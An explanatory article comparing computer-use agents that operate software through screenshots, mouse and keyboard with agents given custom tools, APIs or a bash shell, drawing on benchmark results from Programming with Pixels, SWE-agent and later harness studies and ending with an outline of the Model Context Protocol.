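# General computer-use agents versus custom tools for language models

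## Two ways for a language model to operate software

A language model is a program that takes in text, and in most current systems images too, and produces text. By itself it cannot open a file, send an email or book a meeting. To let it do these things, developers add a second program that reads the model's output and carries out the instructions in it. Together, the two programs make up an agent.

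An agent can operate other software in two broad ways. Programmers can write custom tools for it, which are functions, commands or services that the model calls with text. Or the model can act as a computer-use agent, operating the programs people already use through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. In October 2024, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described the first approach as making the tools fit the model and the second as making the model fit the tools.

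Researchers often name the two approaches after the interfaces they use. An application programming interface (API) is the set of calls through which one program can operate another. A graphical user interface (GUI) is the set of windows, menus and buttons that people use. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025), a comparison by Microsoft researchers, defines an API agent as one limited to a predefined list of calls, and a GUI agent as one that reads the screen and acts on whatever controls it finds.

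### The agent loop

The harness is the program around the model. It gives the model an observation, executes the action the model writes in response, and includes the result in the next observation. Anthropic's current developer guide, *Computer use tool*, sets out this "agent loop" in code. The model never connects to the desktop directly. It requests a click or keystroke, and the developer's program performs it and returns a screenshot or a short text such as "OK". The loop ends when the model replies without requesting an action, or when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds, which is ten in Anthropic's sample code.

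A little notation makes the parts easier to keep separate. Sager, Meyer and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, write *s*ₜ for the state of the computer at step *t*: its running processes, open windows and files. The agent receives only an observation *o*ₜ, which is a partial view of that state. A screenshot, for instance, leaves out a window hidden behind another. The user's instruction is *i*, and the history *h*ₜ holds the earlier observations and actions:

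*h*ₜ = (*o*₀, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*₀, …, *a*ₜ₋₁)

*a*ₜ ~ π( · | *o*ₜ, *i*, *h*ₜ)

Here π is the policy, the rule that chooses the agent's next action based on what it has seen so far. In a modern agent, the policy is the language model with its prompt. The sign ~ means the model draws its action *a*ₜ from a probability distribution, so two runs from the same starting point can differ. The harness executes *a*ₜ, the software moves to a new state *s*ₜ₊₁, the harness captures the observation *o*ₜ₊₁, and the next round begins with a longer history.

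The model needs the history because a single screenshot is seldom enough. An agent buying several items in an online shop, for example, has to know which ones it has already put in the basket. But screenshots take up room. Anthropic estimates each one at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens (the fragments of text or images that models process and companies bill for), so harnesses commonly drop old screenshots and keep the record of actions. Sager and colleagues also point out that most research assumes the screen doesn't change between actions. But if an email notification covers a button just after the harness takes its screenshot, the model will choose its click from an outdated picture.

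### Observations and actions in each approach

With custom tools, the harness lists each tool's name, purpose and accepted values in the prompt. The model picks a tool and fills in the values, and the tool returns its result as text.

Google Calendar has both an ordinary API and such a tool, and their instructions differ. Google's *Events* documents the API request, which programmers build into their own software. The request is a message to a fixed web address, with proof of authorization and a start and end time. Any clock time must include its offset from universal time unless the message names a time zone. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* documents the tool for models, `create_event`. Google supplies it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for describing tools to a model. According to Google's *MCP Reference*, an MCP server translates an outside service's responses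 into a format that an AI application can use. According to the tool's description, the model should instead pass the local time with no offset unless the user stated one, and Google's server will work out the time zone. The description also includes guidance that a programmer would hardly need. When a user asks to "block out the entire day on Monday", the model should mark the event as lasting all day and not limit it to working hours.

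When a model operates software through the screen, it receives a picture but still writes its actions as text. In an example from Anthropic's guide, the model writes the action name `left_click` and the coordinates [512, 742], meaning 512 pixels from the left edge of the screenshot and 742 from the top. Anthropic supplies 17 such actions, including clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing, waiting and zooming in on small print. None is specific to calendars or email, and the same 17 work for any program with a window.

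In a narrow technical sense, the mouse is also a tool, because Anthropic's model requests a click in much the same format as it would a calendar entry. But a custom tool's author builds in more of the application. For example, `create_event` has fields for a title and a start time, while `left_click` has only a position.

The model must recognise that a certain patch of the picture is the Save button and then name a point inside it. Finding the right place on the screen for an intended action is called grounding, and it can fail even when the plan is right. The harness can also cause such a failure. Large displays exceed the model's image size limit, so the harness shrinks the screenshot and must scale the model's coordinates back up. With Anthropic's sample code, a display of 1512 by 982 pixels shrinks to about 88% of its width and height. A click at (440, 264) on the shrunken picture belongs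 at about (500, 300) on the real screen, and a harness that skips the conversion will always click too far up and to the left.

The accessibility tree is an intermediate form between the picture and the tool call. It describes in text the elements on a screen, such as buttons, boxes and headings, and software makers originally provided it for assistive programs like screen readers. An agent that receives the tree can name an element instead of giving its coordinates. If a web page's code contains a button with the identifier "search", the model writes `click(id=search)` and the harness finds the button. The agent still operates the ordinary interface one control at a time, but it reads and writes only text. Sager and colleagues found that actions of this type were the most common among the 87 agents they reviewed, all from research published up to 2024.

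The method's weakness is that it depends on the people who built the application to describe its elements. Web pages and Android apps usually do this fairly consistently. Windows programs, especially older ones, often do it incompletely, and an unlabelled button may be visible on the screen but missing from the tree. Some developers therefore combine the forms by drawing numbered boxes around the controls in the screenshot, and the model responds with a number.

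### One meeting, scheduled both ways

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the two approaches with one request: schedule a one-hour meeting on Google Calendar "for LLM Agent" at 4:00 PM on March 8. Suppose that "LLM Agent" is the title and that the coming March is meant. With Google's tool, the model writes a single call with the three required arguments:

```
create_event
  summary:    "LLM Agent"
  startTime:  "2027-03-08T16:00:00"
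  endTime:    "2027-03-08T17:00:00"
```

The user gave neither an end time nor a year, so the model has to work out 5:00 PM from "one-hour" and the year from today's date. Google's server creates the event and returns a record with an identifier, a link and the stored times. The model reads the record and tells the user that the meeting is in the calendar, so the whole task takes one decision to act and one reply.

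For people, Google's *Create an event* gives a short recipe: open the calendar, click Create, add a title and any event details, click Save. Most of the work hides in "any event details". If the calendar is already open and the user signed in, a computer-use agent might proceed like this, with each numbered line standing for one response from the model:

1. Take a screenshot.
2. Click Create, then take a screenshot of the form that opens.
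3. Click the title box, type "LLM Agent", click the date, take a screenshot.
4. Click March 8, click the start time, take a screenshot.
5. Click 4:00 PM, click the end time, take a screenshot.
6. Click 5:00 PM, click Save, take a screenshot to check the result.

This comes to ten mouse and keyboard actions in six responses, before the closing reply. Anthropic's toolset lets the model request several actions at once. With a harness that accepts one action per response and returns a new picture after each, the same work would take eleven responses. The model cannot group every action, because it cannot give coordinates for a menu that has not opened yet. The count also depends on the route and the page layout. Google's instructions include a shortcut that would save several steps, where the user clicks beside a date and types the title and time into one box. The agent would then have to check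 that the meeting lasts an hour.

Nine of the ten actions are clicks, and each click needs its own point on the screen. Zhang and colleagues argue that errors compound over a sequence like this. If each action had a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, all ten would be right only about 82% of the time. This estimate is too low for an agent that checks its work, because a wrong date is visible on the form and the agent can correct it before saving. A wrong date in the tool call is saved to the calendar immediately, and the model can notice it only afterwards, in the record that Google's server returns.

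Either route should leave the same meeting in the calendar, so they can be tested against each other. A verifier is a program that checks the final state of a task to decide whether the agent completed it. Here it would look for an event with the right title, from four to five o'clock on March 8, regardless of how it got there. OSWorld, a widely used benchmark of desktop tasks, scores agents by final state. *OpenComputer* (2026), a collection of test environments, does the same and compares agents that reach the same result through different interfaces.

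### Why the command line blurs the contrast

The command line is an exception to the division between existing software, which has a screen made for people, and text interfaces, which somebody builds for the model. It is a text interface in which people run programs by typing commands, and it is older than the windows and icons that replaced it for most users. *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) notes that graphical interfaces prevailed because they were easier to use, while command lines can still be more streamlined for repetitive work. Command lines became unpopular largely because people have to remember the commands. A language model has usually seen those commands many times in its training text, and everything it reads and writes on the command line is already text.

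A model could also schedule the calendar meeting this way. Google's documentation shows how to send a request to its calendar service with curl, a standard command-line program for contacting web addresses. A model that can type commands and has the necessary access token could use this existing software to create the event in one line, without seeing a screen or having a calendar tool in its prompt.

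*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) describes agents that did phone tasks using only bash, a common command-line program. On a set of 45 tasks, these agents needed 10.7 steps on average, about half as many as agents that used the phone's screen. The set was designed to show where the command line has the advantage, so the result is weak evidence about phone tasks in general.

A model working from the command line can do only what the existing commands allow. *OpenComputer* left many applications out of its comparison of the two interfaces because their tasks could not be done from a terminal alone. *ClawGUI* (2026), which describes an agent for phones and other devices, gives the same reason for keeping screen control as a fallback. Engineers can add the missing commands by writing a skill layer, a packaged set of commands with instructions that exposes one application's functions to a model.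 The command line then becomes a custom tool again, even though the model still types commands. For this reason, *GUI vs. CLI* (2026), a controlled comparison on 440 desktop tasks, instead distinguishes the two approaches by whether engineers have put the logic that carries out a task in the application's visible interface or in a layer of operations built for the agent.

Zhang and colleagues argued in 2025, without running an experiment, that API agents were generally faster, more reliable and easier to secure, and that GUI agents could reach more software and made their steps visible. How often does a current model still fail when it operates software through the screen, and does it do better on the same task with commands? Who pays to build and maintain a tool, and at what volume of use does that pay off? What can a person watch and stop while an agent works, and does the user or the software's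 owner decide whether an agent may use a program?

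## The case for fitting the model to existing software

The phrase about making the model fit the tools comes from Anthropic's post *Developing a computer use model*, published on 22 October 2024 with a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Until then, developers had built special environments in which a model could do particular tasks. Anthropic wanted Claude to use existing programs as a person would, because so much modern work happens on computers and a model with this skill could do things that AI assistants of the time could not.

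Claude's main new ability was giving the coordinates of a point in a screenshot. In *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, an independent trial from the day of release, Willison (2024) notes that earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not do this reliably. Anthropic trained Claude to count how many pixels across and down to move the cursor. It used only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and kept the model off the internet for safety. Its researchers were surprised at how quickly the skill carried over to other software, and they saw Claude correct itself and try again when a step failed. When Willison asked Claude to open his website and search for pelicans, it succeeded on the first attempt. When he gave it a Sudoku puzzle, it filled in several squares wrongly.

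The reported transfer is central to Anthropic's position. If practice on a calculator prepares a model for a web browser, developers don't have to prepare it for each program separately. But the post presents the transfer as an observation and doesn't break down Claude's performance by program.

The scores from that time are now out of date. Claude completed 14.9% of OSWorld tasks by looking at the screen, and the next-best model of the same kind completed 7.7%. People generally complete 70–75%. Anthropic called the feature slow and often error-prone. Claude could not yet drag or zoom, and it could miss a notification that appeared only briefly between screenshots. While Anthropic was recording demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped one and lost all the footage.

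OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with a model for the same purpose, which powered a web agent named Operator. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) presents the model as "a universal interface" to the digital world. OpenAI had trained it to operate GUIs, so it could work without an API for a particular website or operating system. InfoQ (2025) quotes OpenAI as wanting to widen the range of actions open to agents. The company hoped to move beyond "specialized agent-friendly APIs" and reach the "long tail" of many uses that are each too rare to attract a purpose-built tool. Information Age quotes a simpler version of the idea, that AI would "use the same tools humans rely on daily".

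### Earlier attempts

Researchers tried fitting models to existing software before large language models existed. In December 2016, OpenAI released Universe, a platform that let a program play games and operate websites by receiving screen pixels and sending keystrokes and mouse movements. *World of Bits* (2017), by Tianlin Shi, Andrej Karpathy and colleagues, applied the same idea to web tasks such as filling in forms. Its agents performed much worse than people, and OpenAI later dropped Universe.

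Karpathy, who worked on this research at OpenAI, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025 that it had come far too early. The agents relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a reward when it succeeds. An agent that hasn't learned any language, or what a Submit button does, will almost never complete a form by clicking and typing at random, so it gets almost no rewards to learn from. A modern computer-use agent starts from a language model trained on a great deal of text about forms, buttons and the tasks people do with them.

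### Four arguments for using the screen

Supporters of computer use rely on four arguments that are easy to run together, although each needs different evidence.

The coverage argument is that an agent that reads the screen and clicks could operate programs it could not otherwise use. Many of these programs have no API, and an API may leave out functions that people can use on screen. If people can do their work in a program, its screen must already offer the controls they need, so its makers would not have to change anything for the agent. These programs are the "long tail" that OpenAI had in mind. OpenAI still limited what its agent could do. According to InfoQ, Operator required the user to take over for passwords and refused some high-risk tasks, such as banking transactions.

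Another argument is that one skill can replace many integrations, the pieces of code that connect an agent to particular software. *Programming with Pixels* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) gives examples from software engineering. Agentless, an agent that fixes bugs, depends on a tool that breaks Python files into their parts, so it has to be modified to work well with other languages. EnIGMA adapts an existing coding agent to hacking puzzles, and its developers had to add a debugger, a terminal and a connection tool. People wrote each of these tools by hand, and each could have its own bugs. A model that can operate a code editor could use the editor's existing debugger, terminal and support for many languages.

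The reuse argument applies even to programs that have good APIs. Software companies have spent years building useful functions into their products. A code editor can rename a variable throughout a project without changing unrelated words that have the same spelling, because it keeps a map of the program's structure. Aggarwal and Welleck argue that rebuilding such functions for agents would take a similarly tremendous effort and give a less reliable result. This is a good reason to reuse the editor's functions, but an agent can do that without going through the editor's windows. Some of the advantages they list are APIs. For example, code editors supply test results and performance data in a structured form, which is easier for a program to use than plain text.

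The last argument comes from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton argued that general methods, which improve as computers get faster, had repeatedly overtaken systems built on researchers' own knowledge in fields such as chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, cite Sutton and expect a single general model to replace specialised ones for robots too. On this view, custom tools are also hand-built, and a general model will make them unnecessary.

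Sutton's history is weaker evidence about interfaces than about learning methods. He compared ways of producing intelligent behaviour, whereas a calendar tool gives a model access to a calendar, and a model trained by entirely general methods can still call it. Graphical interfaces are also hand-built, by designers who used what they knew about people. Bash, the command-line program, is a general interface too, since a model can run many existing programs through it. The argument therefore counts against agents whose steps a programmer has laid out in advance, and against narrow tools that duplicate what a model can do by itself, but it does not favour graphical interfaces over text ones.

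### *Programming with Pixels*

Aggarwal and Welleck of Carnegie Mellon University tested these ideas in software engineering, where a computer-use agent had to compete with strong existing agents that used text tools. The researchers set up an environment in which an agent operates Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. In principle, the agent needs nothing else, because the editor has a file browser, a search function, a debugger and a terminal, and supports thousands of extensions.

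Their benchmark has 15 types of task, of which 13 come from existing benchmarks:

- Six types involve writing and editing code. The agent might complete a short function, fix a reported bug in a large project or write tests.
- Four types combine code with pictures or data files. In two of them, the agent sees an image of a web page or a chart and must write code that reproduces it.
- Three types come from specialised fields: hacking puzzles, database queries and mathematical proofs in a formal language.
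- Two types cover the editor's settings and engineering work other than writing code. The agent might change how often the editor saves files, find the slowest function in a program or recover an earlier version of a file.

Verifiers check the outcome, for example by running tests on the files the agent changed. The full benchmark has about 5,400 tasks. To save money, the researchers sampled 300, with 20 of each type, and allowed each agent 20 steps per task.

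The researchers compared a screen-only agent with one that also had two text tools, one for editing files and one for running bash commands. The second design follows the computer-use software that Anthropic released in 2024. Anthropic argued in its post for using software as a person would, but its implementation also gave Claude tools made for a model. As a baseline, the researchers ran mini-swe-agent, a simple coding agent that works only by typing commands. When a task included pictures, they put them directly in the agent's prompt.

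Most of the benchmarks measure the share of tasks completed, though some give partial credit. The average scores below are for Claude Sonnet 4, the newest Claude model in the study.

| Type of task | Screen only | Screen, file editing and bash | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and editing code (6 types) | 14.3% | 53.5% | 49.4% |
| Code with pictures or data (4 types) | 37.3% | 57.8% | 60.3% |
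| Specialised fields (3 types) | 6.7% | 43.9% | 40.0% |
| Editor settings and other engineering (2 types) | 40.0% | 38.3% | 37.5% |
| All 15 types | 22.3% | 50.7% | 48.8% |

The screen-only average is 22.9% in the paper's text and 22.3% in its results table. By either figure, two text tools more than doubled the score. Scores also rose for other models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024), which went from 5.3% to 32.6%.

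The difference is clearest on the simplest coding task, completing a short function. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 100% when it could edit the file with text and 16.7% when it had to use the editor's graphical interface. It could evidently write the functions but had trouble getting the code into the right place with a mouse and keyboard. Agents working this way made basic mistakes, such as wrong indentation, and then failed to fix them.

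The limit of 20 steps may have put the screen-only agent at a disadvantage, since clicking takes more steps than typing a command. Aggarwal and Welleck therefore ran the three bug-fixing benchmarks again with a limit of 250 steps. All three agents improved, but the screen-only agent still averaged only 18.3%, compared with 43.3% for the agent with text tools and 41.7% for mini-swe-agent.

These results changed how *Programming with Pixels* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) described computer-use agents. The first version claimed that they could "approach or even surpass" specialised agents, and suggested that they might supersede agents built on text tools. But the agents behind that claim had file-editing and bash tools. They averaged 46.8%, while the best screen-only agent averaged 10.2%. The version published at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) states that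 agents limited to the screen do significantly worse than specialised coding agents.

One result supports general tools over specialised ones. On the hacking puzzles, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with file editing and bash solved all 20 in the sample, while the best published score, by EnIGMA with its special-purpose tools, was 72%. The advantage did not extend to the mouse, since the same Claude model solved 15% when limited to the screen.

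### Direct access to the editor's functions

File editing and bash let an agent bypass the editor. Aggarwal and Welleck also wanted to see what would happen if agents could use the editor well, so they wrote tools that gave agents the editor's functions as text commands. An agent copying a web page could request a live preview of its work, and an agent writing a database query could test it against the database. According to the first version of the paper, each tool carried out a fixed sequence of ordinary editor actions, so an agent could in principle have done the same by clicking.

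The researchers tried these tools on four types of task and averaged the results over GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Type of task | Screen only | With file editing and bash | With the editor's functions as tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 0% | 15% | 19% |
| Reproducing a web page | 23.5% | 48.1% | 79.5% |
| Reproducing a chart | 2.7% | 25.3% | 61.6% |
| Writing database queries | 0% | 7% | 17% |

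The gain over file editing and bash averages about 20 points. (The paper's text gives the average gain as "up to 13.3%", which does not match its table.) Aggarwal and Welleck see the gain as a sign of how much agents could improve if they learned to use the editor properly. They also accept that hand-built tools would bring some of that improvement sooner.

Both readings are fair, but the experiment supports custom tools more directly. Scores rose when the agents could use the editor's unchanged functions without having to find and operate them on the screen. The result also supports the argument for reusing existing software, because the editor's functions were valuable to the agents. The case for using those functions by mouse depends on training that the models in the study had not yet had.

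Part of the problem was that agents did not try to use the functions. In four renaming tasks, Claude succeeded at one without a hint and at three when the researchers told it that it could use the editor's rename feature. Four tasks are very few, but the pattern elsewhere was similar. Running and debugging features made up only 1.8% of the screen-only agent's activity in the editor, and Aggarwal and Welleck saw no successful use of the debugger or of the tool that measures a program's speed.

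### Whether better models close the gap

Aggarwal and Welleck report that screen-only agents are catching up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024, averaged 10.5% with the screen alone and 45.5% with file editing and bash, a gap of 35.0 points. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, averaged 22.9% and 50.7%, a gap of 27.8 points. The results table gives a slightly lower screen-only average for Claude Sonnet 4, which makes its gap 28.4 points.

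This is an important claim for the case for screens, since a steady trend would eventually remove the advantage of text tools. The average is right, but the paper's scores for each type of task show that two of the 15 produced practically the whole change:

| Type of task | Gap with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gap with Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a chart | 71.2 points | 9.1 points |
| Reproducing a web page | 65.3 points | 26.2 points |
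| Average of the other 13 types | 29.9 points | 30.0 points |
| Average of all 15 types | 35.0 points | 28.4 points |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero at reproducing charts through the screen, and seven months later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68.3%. On the other 13 task types, screen-only agents also improved, but so did agents with text tools, and the average gap between them stayed the same. For completing short functions, the gap grew from 75 points to 83.

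The scores for the two exceptional types also warrant some caution. The scoring gives partial credit for resemblance, so an agent can earn points for a page that only roughly matches. Even with the images hidden, mini-swe-agent scored 40.4% at reproducing web pages. Each type also has only 20 tasks, so one success or failure usually moves a score by five points.

The study shows a gap closing on visual work, but little sign of it closing in ordinary coding before mid-2025. Models have changed a good deal since then. In November 2026, Aggarwal and Welleck found that screen and text interfaces scored within four points of each other on four different kinds of task.

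### Screens made for human eyes and hands

An interface that suits people can be hard for a model to use. A code editor marks a mistake with a thin wavy underline, which a programmer notices at a glance, but the agents in *Programming with Pixels* often missed it. The editor also gives only a subtle sign of which box will receive the next keystroke. One agent, trying to set the line-wrap width, typed "50" into the search box above the setting. Another described text in an input field that was not on the screen.

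Aggarwal and Welleck reviewed 20 runs for each of several models and looked for visual mistakes, meaning a wrong click, a misread screen or an action on the wrong control. They found at least one in 95% of GPT-4o's runs, 35% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 20% of Claude Sonnet 4's. Numbering the controls in the screenshot did not solve the problem, because agents then chose the wrong number. If the sample is typical, however, visual mistakes explain only some of the failures of Claude Sonnet 4, the newest model, which failed most of its screen-only tasks. Poor planning and limited knowledge of the editor's features must account for many of the others.

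The researchers offer two possible reasons why models trained in computer use still struggled. A code editor is unusually crowded, and the companies may not have included one in their training. The second reason, if correct, would limit what we can conclude from Anthropic's observation about the calculator. A model that learns a skill on simple programs may be able to use it on other simple programs but still need further training for dense professional software. One general skill would still replace many integrations, but developers would save less than the argument implies because somebody would have to extend the skill to new kinds of program.

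Agents were also poor at noticing when an action had not worked. In one test, the researchers secretly blocked an action by Gemini 1.5 Pro. The next screenshot showed that nothing had changed, yet the model continued as if the action had succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4 made this mistake in only one of five such tests, so this weakness, at least, seems to be shrinking.

Some tasks do require an agent to see images. Without them, mini-swe-agent's score for reproducing charts fell from 80.2% to 8.1%. But mini-swe-agent received the images in its prompt and never used a mouse, so seeing a picture is a separate ability from operating a window. When Claude had both the screen and text tools, it chose between them fairly sensibly. It used only text tools to complete short functions and only the screen to change the editor's settings. When it reproduced web pages, 87.5% of its actions used the screen,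 often to compare its own page with the original. On the settings tasks, the screen-only version of Claude Sonnet 4 even scored higher, 56.7% against 48.3%, although with 20 tasks this is a difference of fewer than two.

These results weaken the coverage argument less than the others. The advantage of text tools matters little when a program has no API or commands for them to use. But an agent that can open a program cannot necessarily do the work people do in it. Working through the screen, Claude Sonnet 4 solved none of the database queries or formal proofs, though the editor has what a person needs for both. With file editing and bash, its scores rose only to 18.3% on the queries and 16.7% on the proofs, so most of the difficulty lay in the tasks themselves.

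## The case for building tools that fit the model

When an agent misses signals meant for human eyes, supporters of custom tools would change the interface. They argue that an interface should suit its user, and that a language model is a new kind of user. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) draws an analogy with human programmers, who could work in a bare text terminal but benefit from the more powerful features of a code editor. It argues that a model should also benefit from software built around its own abilities, though that software might look nothing like an editor.

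In 2024, there were two reasons to expect that models would need different interfaces from people. Models could not see well enough to operate a crowded graphical program, which is less true today. They also handled text differently from people, and still do. A person can skim a long page and ignore most of it, but a model has to process every word it receives, and irrelevant text can make its answers worse. An interface for a model should therefore return short, relevant text and let the model get a lot done with each action.

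### What a tool definition contains

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, gave models eight tools for working on software, including one that changes a file. In simplified form, its definition looks like this:

```
name:         edit_file
description:  Replace an exact string in a file.
arguments:    path         text, required
              old_text     text, required
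              new_text     text, required
              replace_all  true or false, optional
```

The model selects a tool by writing its name. It cannot see the tool's code, so it depends on the description to know what the tool will do. The word "exact" in the description matters because the model must copy the old text character for character, including the spaces. Each argument has a type, so the harness can reject a call that lacks a path, or has a number where text belongs, before anything happens to the file.

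A tool can return more than the outcome of a call. In Fan and colleagues' harness, editing a Python file triggers a quick check for mistakes such as undefined names, and the model receives the findings along with the result of the edit. It can then fix these mistakes before using a turn to run the tests.

Errors come back as text too. If the model tries to edit a file it has not read in the current session, the harness rejects the edit and returns the rejection as an ordinary result, so the run continues. A message such as "Read the file before editing it" would give the model its next step. A tool's developer can write messages like this for common mistakes, whereas a click that misses its button produces no such message.

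### SWE-agent

Yang and colleagues used the term "agent-computer interface" for the commands an agent can use and the responses it gets. They built one for SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 real problem reports from 12 Python projects. To solve a task, the agent must change the project's code so that a set of tests passes.

Earlier agents worked in a plain shell, a command-line program such as bash. GPT-4 Turbo, the main model in the study, had trouble editing and searching files there. To change a few lines, it had to rewrite the whole file or use a terse substitution command that works poorly across multiple lines. The shell then printed nothing to confirm the change, and a search could return pages of irrelevant matches.

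SWE-agent kept the shell and added simpler commands:

- The search commands list at most 50 matches. If there are more, the model receives advice to search for something more specific.
- The file viewer shows 100 numbered lines at a time and gives the number of lines above and below.
- The edit command replaces a range of lines and immediately displays the new version. If the edit would introduce a serious error, the harness discards it and shows the model what went wrong.
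- The harness shortens all but the last five results to one line each.

With this interface, GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.5% of the tasks. The previous best system, which retrieved relevant files and wrote a fix without testing anything, had solved 3.8%. To see which parts of the interface mattered, Yang and colleagues changed them one at a time and tested each version on 300 of the tasks. Some versions included a worked example in the prompt.

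| Interface for GPT-4 Turbo | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Plain shell, no demonstration | 7.3% |
| Plain shell, with demonstration | 11.0% |
| SWE-agent, no demonstration | 16.3% |
| SWE-agent, with demonstration | 18.0% |
| … without the error check on edits | 15.0% |
| … without the edit command | 10.3% |
| … showing whole files instead of 100 lines | 12.7% |
| … showing search results one at a time | 12.0% |
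| … without the search commands | 15.7% |

The paper reports a gain of 10.7 points over the plain shell, but in that comparison SWE-agent had a demonstration and the shell did not. The gain is 7 points if both have the demonstration and 9 if neither does. Either is still a large improvement for an unchanged model.

The edit command made the biggest difference. On the full benchmark, just over half of the runs included at least one failed edit. An attempt at editing had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but this dropped to 57.2% after a single failure, so catching errors early mattered a lot.

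The results for search tools support the theory most directly. Yang and colleagues modelled one search tool on the search function in human editors, which steps through matches one by one. GPT-4 Turbo did worse with it than with no search commands at all, because it tended to inspect every match until it ran out of budget or room in its prompt, where a person would have stopped and typed a better query. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, since three percentage points is only nine tasks.

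### Agents with only a shell

The same team later built mini-swe-agent, the bash-only baseline in *Programming with Pixels*, with almost none of this. The developers write on its project page that much of their earlier work on tools became unnecessary within about a year as models improved. The new agent's core is about 100 lines of code. With Gemini 3 Pro, the agent solved 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks. This score can't be compared with SWE-agent's 12.5% because the tasks and model differ. But the maintainers of SWE-bench now use the bash-only agent as their standard setup for comparing models.

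*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collected scores that give some indication of when the change came. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 63.2% of the Verified tasks with SWE-agent's tools and 52.8% with mini-swe-agent. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 72.4% and 64.9%, which narrowed the gap from about ten points to 7.5. Gemini 3 Pro solved 76.2% in its developer's own harness and 74.2% with mini-swe-agent. The survey took these figures from separate reports, so they show only a rough trend.

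Fan and colleagues ran a more careful test, giving each model either all eight tools or bash alone while keeping the rest of the harness the same. They used SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The Nemotron models differ mainly in size, shown in their names in billions of parameters.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, eight tools | SWE-bench Verified, bash only | Terminal-Bench, eight tools | Terminal-Bench, bash only |
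|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

The smallest Nemotron needed the tools, while the largest did slightly better without them. On SWE-bench Verified, the largest also cost 53% less per task with bash alone. The difference on Terminal-Bench is only five tasks, and the smallest model's loss was the only statistically significant result there.

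Mistral's result shows that general ability is not enough to predict how well a model does with only bash. With all eight tools, it did better than the largest Nemotron on SWE-bench Verified, but with only bash it lost 23 points, and about a third of those runs ended before it had edited any file. The smallest Nemotron kept calling tools that the researchers had removed, which ended 66% of its bash-only runs on Terminal-Bench. It had evidently learned to call such tools in training. Fan and colleagues caution that their file tools came with automatic checks, so the experiment compares two complete interfaces and doesn't isolate the effect of the commands.

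Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested newer models and accounted for the variation between repeated runs, which most earlier comparisons did not. In one earlier study, the scores from ten runs of the same setup differed by up to six points. Liu and Han therefore compared the effect of changing the harness with the effect of repeating a run. They used mini-swe-agent and two full products, Claude Code and OpenCode, which give the model special file tools and long instructions. Changing the harness altered the outcome of about 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, and so did running the same harness again.

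On a larger set of 445 tasks, four models averaged 0.2 points higher with Claude Code than with mini-swe-agent, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Claude Opus 5.5 solved more than 93% of the tasks it completed in every harness, so a better interface could not help it much. The harness made more difference for some other models. On the 45 hardest tasks, for example, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 in both runs with OpenCode, but 21 and 20 with mini-swe-agent.

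*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It tested three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks, and the harness explained 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for the model. The harness had a larger effect on token use, but the direction varied by model. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task with bash alone and 1.3 million in Pi, a small harness with separate tools for reading, searching and editing. The largest Nemotron used fewer tokens with bash.

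SWE-agent's edit command compensated for a weakness of GPT-4 Turbo. Later models could make correct edits with ordinary commands, so the command lost most of its value. An interface designed to correct a model's mistakes is likely to lose value as models improve, although it may remain worthwhile for a small, cheap model. Model makers can keep a tool useful for longer by training models to use it. Liu and Han cite research in which models trained on one harness lost as much as 29 points in another.

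However, these studies are mostly about coding, which suits a shell unusually well because programs are text files and models know the usual commands. The programmer Armin Ronacher wrote in 2025 that agents could be frustrating to use with a command whose syntax was missing from their training data, and that they lost track of sessions that ran over several turns, such as when controlling a debugger. Skill with bash also does not give a model access to a company's booking system if nobody has written a command for it, so a tool that provides this access stays useful however capable the model becomes.

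### The Model Context Protocol

Without a common protocol, developers would have to write a separate connection between each agent and each service it uses. With 10 agents and 50 services, that could mean 500 connections. If every agent and service supports the same protocol, developers need only 60 implementations, one for each. This is the practical argument for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024.

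An MCP connection has three parts. The host is the application that the user runs, such as Claude Code. The server is a program that offers one service's tools. Inside the host, a client maintains the connection to a server. They exchange messages in JSON-RPC 2.0, a simple text format for requests and responses. A typical session goes like this:

1. The client connects to the server, and they establish which version of the protocol and which features they both support.
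2. The client asks for a list of tools. The server replies with a name, a description and the accepted arguments for each one. This step is called discovery.
3. The host puts these definitions in the model's prompt.
4. The model writes a call, and the client forwards it to the server.
5. The server carries out the call, often through the service's ordinary API, and returns a result or an error. The host adds this to the history.

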